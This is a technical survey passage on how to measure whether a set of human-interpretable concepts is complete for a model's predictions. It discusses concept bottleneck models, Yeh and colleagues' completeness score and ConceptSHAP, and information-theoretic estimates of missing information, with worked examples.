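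Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case mathematically. They assumed normally distributed inputs with *d* dimensions, *k* concepts that are noisy linear functions of the input, and a numerical target that is a noisy linear function of the concepts. The input affects the target only through the concepts, so the concept set is complete by assumption. They then compared the excess error of an independent bottleneck with that of an ordinary linear regression from input to target. Excess error is the part of the error that more data would remove. For large training sets, they found that

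excess error of bottleneck / excess error of ordinary model ≤ ((*k*/*d*)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the target. Take 10 concepts and 1,000 input dimensions. If the concepts are as noisy as the target, the bottleneck has at most about half the excess error of the ordinary model. If the concept noise has a tenth of the variance, it has at most a tenth of the excess error. Very noisy concepts push the bound towards 1, where it no longer guarantees an advantage. Both excess errors shrink to zero as data accumulate, so the bottleneck's lead disappears in the end.

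This analysis does not cover incomplete concept lists, which Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar addressed in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (2024). They considered models built on CLIP, a network that converts images and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a shared space. Each concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and its score is how far an image's embedding extends in that direction. They assumed that the embeddings vary equally in all directions and that the label is an exact linear function of the embedding, and they measured error by squared loss. Their ε, which is different from the error rate above, is the squared size of the part of the true labelling rule that lies outside the concept directions. In this linear setting, ε is zero when the concepts are complete.

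Their theorem writes the bottleneck's expected loss as the sum of two terms. The first is the ordinary model's loss multiplied by a factor below 1, which is smaller for shorter concept lists. The second is a penalty that is proportional to ε and grows with the number of training examples. The exact formula is doubtful because the proof assumes that the pseudo-inverse of a product of two matrices is the product of their pseudo-inverses in reverse order, which is not true in general.

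The direction of the result holds for a simpler reason. Suppose the space has 500 dimensions and 20 concepts are complete. The bottleneck has 20 unknown weights, and since the labels contain no noise, 20 varied examples are enough to determine them. The ordinary model has 500 unknown weights and needs 500 examples. If the concepts are incomplete, the bottleneck's loss can never fall below ε, while the ordinary model's loss reaches zero at 500 examples. A bottleneck with a short, slightly incomplete list of concepts can therefore have a lower loss than the ordinary model when examples are few, but a higher loss once there are enough examples to determine all 500 weights.

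Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, such as cats and ships. They asked GPT-4 to propose concepts for each class, such as "floppy ears" for dogs, and used CLIP to score every image for every concept. They trained linear models on 40 to 10,000 images. Lists of fewer than 100 concepts did best with few training images, and longer lists did best with many. This fits the theory, though CLIP's soft scores may also carry information that the concepts do not.

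### Knee X-rays and birds in 2020

Koh and colleagues had already found a slight gain in accuracy on knee X-rays and a loss on birds. They also trained a black-box model that predicted the concepts as a side task but did not have to base its answer on them. The X-ray errors below are root-mean-square errors on the 0-to-3 severity scale.

| Model | X-ray error | Bird error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
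| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Black box | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Black box with concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On X-rays, the sequential and joint bottlenecks beat the plain black box by more than the variation between training runs, while the independent bottleneck's lead was within that variation. The sequential bottleneck also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the plain black box. But a black box trained to predict the concepts as a side task did nearly as well as the best bottlenecks, with a difference small enough to be chance. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra labels rather than from forcing the answer through the concepts.

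The concepts suited the X-ray task unusually well because radiologists use the same features, such as bone spurs and narrowed joints, to assign the severity grade. The dataset recorded most of these features only for patients who had reached grade 2 at some point, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. As a result, the concepts could not distinguish most knees of grade 0 from those of grade 1. The researchers merged these two grades, because the concept set would clearly have been incomplete on the original five-grade scale.

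They also dropped eight of the 18 available clinical features because almost no X-ray showed them. Adding a feature cannot make a list less complete, but including these eight made the bottleneck models less accurate, since there were too few examples to learn them from.

On birds, concept labels helped only when predicting them was a side task. We cannot tell from the bottlenecks' error rates alone whether the models lacked necessary concepts or predicted the concepts poorly. The majority-vote labels, which Saralajew and colleagues later audited, make this even harder to determine.

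### When the test images differ from the training images

The argument that a bottleneck cannot beat a black box with unlimited data assumes that the images are of the same kind in training and in use. If the images change, a black box may have learned a shortcut that no longer works. Koh and colleagues tested this by cutting the birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They paired each species with one type of place, such as a forest path, for training and shuffled the pairings for the test.

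The black box misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the independent and joint bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one. Many species share each concept, so the encoder was trained on black wings against many backgrounds and was less likely to associate them with any one background. Koh and colleagues caution that an arbitrary concept set might not give this protection.

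Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar found a similar advantage on MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by context. In one test, they trained models to tell cats from dogs on 1,700 images in which most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors. The concept model's advantage over a linear model on the full CLIP embedding grew as this imbalance became stronger. In another test, they trained models on animals or vehicles in some settings and tested them in others, such as dogs photographed with shelves. The concept model was more accurate in all 12 cases, typically by over 10 percentage points.

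For the cats and dogs, the researchers checked by hand that no concept described the surroundings. Leaving out a concept like "indoors" makes the list less complete for the training images, where the setting helps predict the animal, but it helps the model stay accurate when the setting changes.

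## The completeness score

The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues tests a concept set without training a bottleneck model, whose encoder and label predictor would also affect the result. It measures how much of a trained black-box network's accuracy remains when only concept scores can pass through one of its layers.

A network computes its answer layer by layer, and the numbers that a layer passes on are its activations. Each concept is a direction in the space of activations, given by one weight for each activation. To find a direction for "striped", one can train a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped pictures from those of other pictures, and use its weights as the direction. An algorithm can also search for useful directions, which people then name.

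The calculation has six steps:

1. Split the network at a chosen layer. The part before the split turns the input into activations, and the part after it, *h*, turns activations into an answer.
2. Project the activations onto each concept direction by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. For images, do this separately for each part of the picture. In the paper's example, a late layer of the network VGG-16 has a 7 × 7 grid of positions with 512 activations each.
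3. Set every projection below a threshold β to zero, because a low value means only that the concept is absent. Then rescale the values at each position so that their squares sum to 1. The results are the concept scores *v*(*x*).
4. Train a map *g* that turns the concept scores back into activations for the whole layer. Yeh and colleagues used a two-layer network with 500 hidden units.
5. Feed the output of *g* into *h*, leaving *h* unchanged, and measure how often the answer is correct.
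6. Subtract chance accuracy from this figure and from the original network's accuracy, and divide the first result by the second.

As a formula, with *f* for the original network, *y* for the correct label and *a* for chance accuracy, the score is

η = (max over *g* of P[*h*(*g*(*v*(*x*))) = *y*] − *a*) / (P[*f*(*x*) = *y*] − *a*)

Suppose the original network is right 90% of the time, predictions made from the concept scores can be right at most 70% of the time, and guessing among ten equally common classes is right 10% of the time. The completeness score is then (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75.

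Yeh and colleagues keep *h* fixed so that the score reflects the network under study, and because training *g* alone takes less compute than training a new classifier. The first reason is weaker than it seems, because the definition allows any *g*. As long as *h* returns each label for at least some activations, *g* can compute the best label from the concept scores and then output activations that *h* maps to that label. The formula's numerator therefore contains the accuracy of the best possible classifier from concept scores to labels, as the 2022 review by Yeh and colleagues also describes it. Fixing *h* makes a difference only because a real *g* has limited size and training.

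### All the concepts but one

Yeh and colleagues give an example in which the label is whether a series of coin tosses has an odd number of heads. The full set of tosses has a completeness score of 1, but a set missing one toss scores 0, because it allows only chance accuracy.

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is a widely used method that rates concepts one at a time. A concept's score for a class is the share of that class's inputs for which a small step in the concept's direction raises the network's output for the class. If the inputs are two coin tosses and the label is "odd" when exactly one is heads, a step towards heads on the first toss makes "odd" more likely when the second toss is tails and less likely when it is heads. The first toss would therefore score about 50%, as if it were irrelevant, even though the label depends on it.

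A conference reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues called the example pathological, because part of a concept set usually gives part of the answer. The reviewer also worried that such cases would make complete sets hard to find by optimisation. Someone adding tosses to the list one at a time would see a score of 0 until the last toss, so the score couldn't guide the search.

### Dividing the score among the concepts

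The completeness score belongs to a whole set. To divide it among the members, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. They call the result ConceptSHAP. For a concept *i* in a set of *m* concepts, it is

*sᵢ* = Σ [(*m* − |*S*| − 1)! |*S*|! / *m*!] · [η(*S* with *i*) − η(*S*)]

The sum runs over every subset *S* of the other concepts. It equals the average amount that adding concept *i* raises the score, across all possible orders of adding the concepts.

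Suppose "striped chest" alone scores 0.50, "curved beak" alone scores 0.30, and the two together score 0.75. The chest adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.45 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.475. The beak adds 0.30 or 0.25, so its share is 0.275. The shares sum to 0.75, the score of the pair.

ConceptSHAP is the only rule that satisfies all four of these properties: the shares sum to the set's score, interchangeable concepts get equal shares, a concept that never adds anything gets zero, and the shares for a weighted sum of two completeness scores equal the same weighted sum of the shares for each score. In the two-toss example, each toss gets 0.5, though neither is useful alone. If a list contains the same concept twice and that concept scores 0.6, each copy gets 0.3. A small share can therefore mean that a concept is redundant rather than uninformative.

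The number of subsets doubles with each added concept, so the researchers estimate the shares by regression when the list is long. They also compute shares for one class at a time, using only the accuracy on that class.

### The link to principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. A linear map can reconstruct the data from the first *m* of these directions with the least squared error possible for any *m* directions. In an appendix, Yeh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these *m* directions also maximise a version of the completeness score that uses squared error instead of accuracy.

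The proof needs *h* to preserve distances, *g* to be linear, and the concept scores to be plain projections of an undivided input. The network must also always give the correct label a probability of 100%. PCA gives the smallest error at the layer, and because *h* preserves distances, the error at the output is also the smallest possible. The original network's output equals the correct labels, so the reconstructed answers are as close to those labels as *m* directions allow.

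The paper calls these conditions extremely stringent. In real networks, a small change in the activations can alter the answer, and a large one can have no effect on it. If lighting causes most of the variation in a layer but the answer depends only on stripes, the first principal component will mostly capture lighting and may score 0, while a direction with much less variation scores 1.

### The original experiments

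Yeh and colleagues first tested the score on synthetic images with a known complete set of concepts. Each of 15 shapes appeared with a probability of one half, in a random colour and position. The network had to predict 15 yes-or-no labels, all of which depended only on the first five shapes. One label was true if exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present.

The researchers searched for five directions with a training objective that rewarded completeness. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten image patches closest to each direction and picked the shape the patches shared. Each student judged two of five search methods, so every method had eight judges. The students identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, compared with averages of 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with k-means clustering, and 3.0 and 2.8 with two versions of ACE, an older concept-discovery method. The completeness score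 stayed above 0.93 over a range of settings. This was an easy case because the relevant concepts were separate objects with distinct outlines.

The second test used a network that could recognise 50 kinds of animal in photographs with 90% accuracy. The researchers found 70 directions, removed near-duplicates and kept 53. This set scored above 0.9 over a range of settings and outscored the sets from the other methods. One direction corresponded to grass and was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, which suggests that the network relied partly on the background. The high score is not surprising in itself, though, because 53 directions are enough to have one for each animal.

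In the text experiment, a network classified film reviews as positive or negative, also with 90% accuracy. Here a concept was a direction in the activations for ten consecutive words. Four concepts together scored 0.97, which means they allowed about 89% accuracy.

| Concept | Frequent words nearby | ConceptSHAP | Average output after adding its phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
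| 2 | not, too, doesn't | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, good | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfect, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

For the last column, the researchers added five phrases typical of a concept to the end of every test review. Before this, the average output was 0.516, where higher means more positive. The added phrases moved the average in the expected direction for all four concepts. A reviewer asked for a control with random words and later accepted the researchers' reply, but the paper reports no such control.

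Concept 1 moved the output more than concept 2 but has a smaller ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. A concept's ConceptSHAP value is its share of the completeness score, so it measures how much the concept contributes to accuracy, which differs from how much it can change the output. The four values should sum to the set's score of 0.97 but sum to 0.901, and the paper does not explain the gap.

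These concepts are also close to the label itself. We learn rather little from being told that a network calls a review negative because it contains negative phrases, even if the explanation is nearly complete.

### A formula for a single concept

For one yes-or-no concept and a model with a yes-or-no output, there is no need to train *g*. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, write the concept *c* and the model's output *o* as +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". They take the model's output, instead of the correct label, as the thing to predict. The best accuracy is then

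½ + ½ · ( |E[*o*|*c*=1]| · P(*c*=1) + |E[*o*|*c*=−1]| · P(*c*=−1) )

where E[*o*|*c*=1] is the average output when the concept is present. For each value of the concept, the best prediction is simply the model's more common output. If the output is "yes" for a share *p* of those inputs, the average output is 2*p* − 1 and the more common output has a share of ½ + ½|2*p* − 1|. Averaging over the two concept values gives the formula.

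This is the accuracy before normalisation. The model always agrees with itself, so its accuracy is 1. With chance accuracy at ½, the completeness score is the expression in the large brackets.

A high completeness score means that the concepts predict the model's answer, whether or not the model uses them. The 2022 review by Yeh and colleagues gives the example of a model that classifies animals only as white or black. The data contain equally many cats and dogs, and 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. If the output is +1 for white and −1 for black, it averages 0.8 for cats and −0.8 for dogs. The concept "cat" predicts the output with 90% accuracy and has a completeness score of 0.8, although the model does not use species. Yeh and colleagues use this to criticise TCAV, but the example applies equally to completeness.

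Feng and colleagues conclude that the completeness score measures whether a concept is sufficient for an output, while TCAV, under some assumptions, measures whether it is necessary. For example, belonging to the cat family is necessary for being a Persian cat but far from sufficient. With several concepts, the same counting works for each combination of values, but as concepts are added, the combinations soon outnumber the examples, and a trained *g* becomes the practical choice.

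### Restaurant reviews

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) applied the score to restaurant reviews. Crowd workers rewrote 2,299 real reviews to change one aspect at a time, such as making a rude waiter friendly, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. The researchers then trained four kinds of language model to predict the overall rating. The four aspects together (food, service, ambiance and noise) had a completeness score above 0.9 for every model.

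The scores for the four aspects probably also carried the sentiment of the review, which the models' activations had to contain. The result therefore may not mean that the models based their ratings almost entirely on those aspects. The researchers had trained each direction to separate reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that don't, whatever the reviewer thought of it. Whether a review mentions the food should have little to do with how many stars it gives, so scores that measured only mentions could hardly have recovered over 90% of the models' accuracy above chance.

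Abraham and colleagues also used the rewritten reviews to test ConceptSHAP. They measured how a model's output changed between two versions of a review and compared this with the change that each explanation method predicted. The distance between the two is 0 when the predicted change has exactly the right direction and about 1 for random predictions. ConceptSHAP's distances ranged from 1.00 to 1.21, so it never did better than random predictions. A simple baseline, which looked up another real review with the desired aspects, had distances between 0.59 and 0.78.

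ConceptSHAP was at a disadvantage in this test because it was designed to explain accuracy over a whole dataset. The researchers had to adapt it to single reviews, and the adapted version did not account for whether an aspect was getting better or worse. In some settings, it predicted the size of the change better than random guessing. But a set of concepts with a completeness score above 0.9 did not show which way the output would move when a concept changed.

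### Graph networks

*GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to graph neural networks, which classify sets of connected points, such as molecules, or the individual points in them. It grouped the activations into clusters and treated each one as a concept. A decision tree then predicted the correct label from the cluster.

They report the tree's accuracy as the "completeness score". Unlike the original score, it does not subtract chance or divide by the model's accuracy, and it does not use the second half of the network. The last column below shows scores with the original normalisation for five of their seven datasets, assuming that chance means guessing evenly among the classes.

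| Dataset | Classes | Published score | Model accuracy | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes (artificial) | 4 | 0.964 | 0.956 | 1.01 |
| BA-Community (artificial) | 8 | 0.678 | 0.990 | 0.64 |
| Tree-Cycles (artificial) | 2 | 0.949 | 0.955 | 0.99 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 2 | 0.713 | 0.869 | 0.58 |
| REDDIT-BINARY (discussions) | 2 | 0.967 | 0.899 | 1.17 |

Magister and colleagues say the concepts describe 71.3% of the molecule dataset. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the concepts recover only 58% of the model's advantage over guessing. The abstract gives an average score of 0.753, but the seven published values average 0.891.

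Some normalised scores are above 1 because the tree predicts the correct labels and can be right where the network is wrong. The original score can also exceed 1, because *g* can correct the network's mistakes.

### What else changes the score

A weak *g* makes concepts look less complete than they are. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two concepts, the cut comes just before a linear output layer, and *g* is also linear. Predictions from the concept scores are then correct for at most three of the four combinations, so a complete pair of concepts scores at most 0.5. A more flexible *g* can raise the score to 1, but with few examples it may overfit, which lowers the score again. One reviewer asked Yeh and colleagues about the choice of *g* and of the layer, and found their reply convincing. The paper's appendix varies the threshold and other settings, but not *g* or the layer.

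The choice of layer matters because activations near the output contain little besides the answer. If only a linear output layer remains, the answer for ten classes depends on ten weighted sums of the activations. Ignoring the threshold and rescaling, ten directions are then enough for a score of 1, even if they mean nothing to people. Earlier layers contain more detail and usually need more directions. Yeh and colleagues advise starting at the layer closest to the output and moving back until the user is happy. The same reviewer considered this extremely subjective.

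Arbitrary directions can also score 1 if there are enough of them. In a layer with 512 activations per position, any 512 independent directions determine all the activations, and *g* only has to reverse the projection. A threshold at zero removes the negative values, but adding the opposite of each direction restores them. Fewer directions may be enough, because even a random direction carries some predictive information, as the 2022 review by Yeh and colleagues points out. Random concepts cause the same problem in linear bottleneck models. To interpret a score, one should therefore compare it with the score of the same number of random directions.

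The number of concepts also understates how much information *g* receives. With ten concepts at 49 positions, *g* gets 490 numbers, which show where in the picture each concept occurs and how strongly. This is far more information than a person gets from reading only the ten names.

Chance accuracy is ambiguous when some labels are more common than others. Yeh and colleagues define it as the accuracy of random prediction and intend it to make the lowest score 0. But if 90% of patients are healthy, the network is always right, and chance is set at 50%, then always answering "healthy" scores (90 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.8 without using any concepts. The lowest score is 0 only if chance means the accuracy of the best constant answer.

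The score also depends on how accurate the original network is. With chance at 50%, concepts that allow 58% accuracy score 0.8 if the network is right 60% of the time, but only 0.2 if it is right 90% of the time. Researchers use the same kind of ratio for language models, where it has the same weakness. Concepts can also score 1 without reproducing the network's answers. If the network and the predictions made from the concepts are each right 90% of the time but err on different inputs, they disagree on 20% of inputs. Feng and colleagues avoid this second problem by predicting the model's own output.

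Finally, the score measures accuracy but not confidence. A concept set can therefore score 1 and still lack information needed by some users, such as a surgeon who operates only above a certain probability of disease.

### Completeness and human understanding

To make the concepts they find easier to understand, Yeh and colleagues add a separate term, a regulariser, to the search. They maximise the fit to the labels plus

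λ₁ · (average similarity of each concept to its *K* nearest patches) − λ₂ · (average similarity between concepts)

A patch is a part of a training input, such as a region of a photograph or ten words of a review. *K* is about half the number of examples in a typical class. The first part favours directions that many real patches match closely, so that a person can see what those patches share. The second part discourages the search from finding the same concept twice.

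This makes it more likely that people will recognise the concepts, but it measures similarity by the network's activations, so two patches can count as similar because of a texture that nobody notices. The researchers recommend raising λ₁ and λ₂ as far as possible while completeness stays high, usually above 0.95.

The graph networks show that a nearly complete set of concepts can still be hard to understand. Magister and colleagues measured how alike a concept's examples were by counting the changes needed to turn one into another. On the Reddit discussions, where the concepts predicted the label with 96.7% accuracy, the average was 5.4 changes, and 14 for the least consistent concept.

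Yeh and colleagues tested human understanding only on the synthetic shapes, where every correct answer was on a list of 15. For the animal photographs, they named concepts such as "grass" themselves. One reviewer asked for a test in which people would look at examples of a concept in real photographs and then decide which new photographs contain it. Such a test would measure whether a person can check the concept without the network's help, which the completeness score does not measure.

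## Estimating the missing information in bits

Unlike the completeness score, the missing information I(*Y*;*X*|*C*) reflects differences in confidence. Computing it exactly requires the true probability of each species for each photograph. Nobody knows these probabilities, so researchers have to estimate the missing information from examples.

### From counts to bits

When the list of concepts is short, counting can be enough to estimate the missing information. Suppose someone examines 80 sparrows in a marsh and records two concepts for each, "striped chest" and "curved beak". In this invented example, a bird is a Savannah sparrow if it has both features or if it has a notched tail, but neither concept describes the tail.

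| Striped chest | Curved beak | Savannah | Le Conte's | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 4 | 16 | 0.72 |
| yes | no | 8 | 12 | 0.97 |
| no | yes | 8 | 12 | 0.97 |
| yes | yes | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Of the birds with neither feature, 20% are Savannah sparrows, which leaves −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the species. The other entropies come from the same formula. Each combination covers a quarter of the birds, so

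H(*Y*|*C*) = ¼ (0.72 + 0.97 + 0.97 + 0) ≈ 0.67 bits

A photograph that shows the whole bird is enough to identify the species, so H(*Y*|*X*,*C*) is zero and the missing information is 0.67 bits. The two species are equally common, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit and the two concepts supply the other 0.33 bits.

Counting fails for long lists of concepts. CUB's 112 concepts have 2¹¹² possible combinations, but the dataset has only 11,788 photographs. If every photograph had its own combination, each combination would appear to determine the species, and counting would estimate the missing information as zero even for a poor list.

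The error starts well before that point. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) shows that, with *n* examples, counting makes the conditional entropy too low by about

*r*(*s* − 1) / 2*n* nats

where *r* is the number of concept combinations and *s* the number of labels. For the 80 sparrows, this is only 0.04 bits. For CUB's 200 species, a list of just seven concepts would already give about 1.6 bits, and with so few photographs per combination the formula itself becomes unreliable.

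### Subtracting two log-losses

Researchers usually estimate the missing information with trained predictors instead of counting. They train one predictor on *C* and another on both *C* and *X*, measure the log-loss of each on new examples, and subtract the second loss from the first. If both predictors were ideal, the difference would equal the missing information.

Neither predictor will be perfect. Even with unlimited test data, the log-loss of each exceeds the entropy it stands for by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the penalty for wrong probabilities. If the penalties are *D*₁ for the concept predictor and *D*₂ for the predictor that also has the photograph, then

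estimate = I(*Y*;*X*|*C*) + *D*₁ − *D*₂

Both penalties are unknown, so the estimate can be too high or too low. McAllester and Stratos point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) that such a difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

The estimate can go wrong in the sparrow example. Suppose the concept predictor is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the concept values into a probability. Its best fit gives a bird a 10% probability of being a Savannah sparrow if it has neither feature, 50% if it has one and 90% if it has both. The true shares are 20%, 40% and 100%, so the predictor's log-loss is 0.73 bits instead of the 0.67 it would have if it predicted those shares. If the photograph predictor were perfect, the estimate would be 0.73 bits. If the photograph predictor had a log-loss of 0.30 bits, the estimate would fall to 0.43.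 If it had overfitted badly and its log-loss were 0.90, the estimate would be −0.17, which is impossible because an amount of information can't be negative.

The concept predictor's log-loss alone gives an upper limit on the missing information. Apart from sampling error, the log-loss is at least H(*Y*|*C*), and the missing information is at most H(*Y*|*C*). For the sparrows, the logistic regression gives a limit of 0.73 bits, regardless of how the photograph predictor performs. The limit is useful when photographs nearly always determine the label, but it can be far too high when they leave substantial uncertainty.

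Taking both sets of probabilities from the same model gives a lower limit on the missing information. *ML-PWS* (2025) proves this for the information between two time series, and the argument carries over to concepts. The method trains only the predictor that has the photograph, then averages its outputs over all photographs with the same concept values to get the concept-only probabilities. The difference in log-loss is then, on average, no higher than the missing information, though it can still be negative. The averaging needs many photographs for each combination of concept values, so long concept lists are a problem here too.

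McAllester and Stratos also prove that no method that works for every possible distribution can guarantee, with high confidence, a lower bound on mutual information much above 2 ln *N* + 5 nats from *N* examples. This limit matters when the true value might be hundreds of bits. With 11,788 examples it is about 34 bits, while the identity of one of 200 species carries at most 7.64 bits, so the practical obstacle for concept sets is the quality of the predictors.

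### Making the difference more reliable

Overconfidence is a common cause of error. Suppose a predictor that chooses between two species is right 90% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Its log-loss is 0.68 bits, compared with 0.47 bits if it gave a probability of 90%. If only the photograph predictor is overconfident, the estimate of the missing information is too low.

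*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between two log-losses to estimate how much information concept scores add to the true concept values. It corrects the predictors' confidence with temperature scaling, which doesn't change their answers. On synthetic data with up to 10,000 examples, the estimates depended heavily on the choice of predictor. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, most reliably tracked the changes built into the data. Random forests, which also combine decision trees, often gave negative estimates. These tests checked whether the estimates moved in the right direction, which is easier than getting the number of bits right.

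Other estimators don't need trained predictors. The KSG method, for example, uses the distances between neighbouring data points. *When Does Text Inform?* (Andrews and Mengaldo, 2026) cites a rule that KSG becomes unreliable when the number of dimensions exceeds √(*N*/2). For CUB this limit is about 77, which is lower than the number of concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) keeps the number of dimensions low by applying KSG to one concept at a time, but separate values for each concept cannot show what information the whole list lacks.

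Andrews and Mengaldo compared six estimators on a question of the same form, which is how much a written note adds to a forecast based on a signal's past values. In one test, they generated the signal themselves, so they knew which notes were correct, incorrect or irrelevant. With 1,279 time points, all six estimators ranked the correct notes as the most informative. On seven real datasets, where the notes added less, the KSG estimator gave negative values when the signal's past already predicted its future well. This happens because KSG subtracts one estimate from another, and their errors do not cancel.

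One recommended check is to compare an estimate with what the same method gives on shuffled data. For concepts, one could shuffle the photographs among birds with identical concept values and retrain the photograph predictor. The shuffled photographs add no information beyond the concepts, so any remaining difference in log-loss is an error of the method. This check needs several birds for each combination of concept values, so it works best with short lists of concepts.

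### From accuracy to bits

Many papers report only accuracy. Fano's inequality converts it into a limit on the missing information. If a predictor using the concepts errs with probability *e* and there are *M* labels, then

H(*Y*|*C*) ≤ h(*e*) + *e* log₂(*M* − 1)

where h(*e*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *e*. The proof in *Quantum information theory* splits the uncertainty into two questions. Whether the guess is wrong accounts for at most h(*e*) bits. When it is wrong, finding the right label among the other *M* − 1 takes at most log₂(*M* − 1) bits.

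Saralajew and colleagues found that a small neural network could name the species from CUB's original concept annotations 37.5% of the time. The error rate is 0.625, so the limit is

0.95 + 0.625 × log₂ 199 ≈ 5.7 bits

If the 200 species are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is 7.6 bits. The concepts therefore carry at least 1.9 bits about the species, and at most 5.7 bits are missing. These limits hold even if a better predictor exists, though they assume the measured accuracy is exact.

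The inequality also gives the lowest possible error for a given number of missing bits. If 2 bits are missing in a task with 200 labels, H(*Y*|*C*) is at least 2 bits. Solving for *e* then shows that any predictor using only the concepts is wrong at least 17% of the time.

The same accuracy is compatible with a wide range of conditional entropies. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) presents Fano's bound alongside one by Kovalevskij, which gives the maximum error for a given conditional entropy. If 37.5% were the best achievable accuracy on CUB, the two bounds together would put H(*Y*|*C*) between 1.4 and 5.7 bits. It would be near the low end if the concepts always narrowed the choice to two or three equally likely species, and near the high end if the true species could be any of the other 199 whenever the best guess was wrong. The range is narrower with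 only two labels. For the 80 sparrows, the best achievable accuracy is 75%, which puts H(*Y*|*C*) between 0.5 and 0.81 bits, and the true value is 0.67.

### Information that a given reader can use

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an encrypted message in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The encrypted message holds the same information as the plain text, since enough computation would break the code, but someone who cannot break it learns nothing.

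They propose a measure called predictive *V*-information, where *V* is the set of predictors that the reader can use, such as all logistic regressions. The *V*-entropy H_V(*Y*|*C*) is the lowest log-loss that any predictor in *V* can achieve from the concepts, and H_V(*Y*) is the lowest without them. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(*C* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y*|*C*)

The set *V* must include predictors that ignore their input, so that *V*-information is never negative. If *V* contains every possible predictor, *V*-information equals mutual information.

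Computation can increase *V*-information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for it. For example, decrypting a message increases the *V*-information available to someone who can read only plain text. A concept encoder can likewise increase the *V*-information available to a simple label predictor, which could make little use of raw pixels.

For the sparrows, a logistic regression gets 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 bits from the two concepts, while an unrestricted reader gets 0.33. A third concept, "striped chest and curved beak", adds no information for an unrestricted reader because its value follows from the other two. But adding it lets the logistic regression match all the true shares and get 0.33 bits as well.

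The missing information also has a usable version, H_V(*Y*|*C*) − H_V(*Y*|*C*,*X*), so whether a concept list is complete depends on *V*, the family of models used to predict *Y*. Almost any list can look complete if the models in *V* are weak. If *V* contains only weighted sums of concept values and raw pixels, the pixels may add almost nothing, even when a better model could detect the notched tail in them.

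*V*-information is also easier to estimate, because it only requires finding the best predictor in a known set. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error. The bound shrinks with more data and is larger for more flexible sets of predictors, but it is loose. With 11,788 examples and no predicted probability below 1%, the part that does not depend on flexibility is alone about 0.33 bits at 95% confidence. Training a neural network may also fail to find the best predictor in the set.

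The theory also applies to the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, which uses a trained map to feed concept scores into the unchanged rest of the network. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) analyse the same construction for any two representations. They prove that the usable information missing from the concept scores but present in the activations equals the rise in log-loss when the concept scores, passed through the best available map, replace the activations, or zero if log-loss does not rise. Here the set *V* consists of the rest of the network, either alone or preceded by one of the available maps. Researchers measuring completeness can therefore get a result in bits by recording log-loss as well as accuracy.

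*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calculates *V*-information for single examples. For concepts, this would be a bird's log-loss without the photograph minus its log-loss with it. The four Savannah sparrows with neither a striped chest nor a curved beak each have a difference of 2.32 bits, the largest in the marsh. Looking at their photographs would be a good way to discover that the list needs a concept for the tail.

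### Three measures on the same birds

The table compares four concept lists for the 80 sparrows. It assumes that the original network is always right, that chance accuracy is 50%, and that the logistic regression receives the chest, beak and tail from the photograph as ready-made yes-or-no values.

| Concept list | Completeness score | Log-loss difference, ideal predictors (bits missing) | *V*-information, logistic regression (bits missing) |
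|---|---|---|---|
| chest, beak | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "chest and beak" only | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| chest, beak, "chest and beak" | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| chest, beak, tail | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three lists without the tail have the same completeness score because each allows 75% accuracy. The log-loss difference shows that merging the two original concepts loses a little information, because the merged concept doesn't separate birds with one feature from birds with neither. But the logistic regression does better with the merged concept alone than with the two originals, because it cannot compute the combination from them.

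A log-loss difference measured in practice rarely matches the ideal column. If both predictors are logistic regressions, the difference estimates the last column, regardless of how much data there is. More flexible predictors bring the estimate closer to the true missing information when there are many examples, but they overfit more easily when there are few.

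## How concept scores carry more than the concepts say

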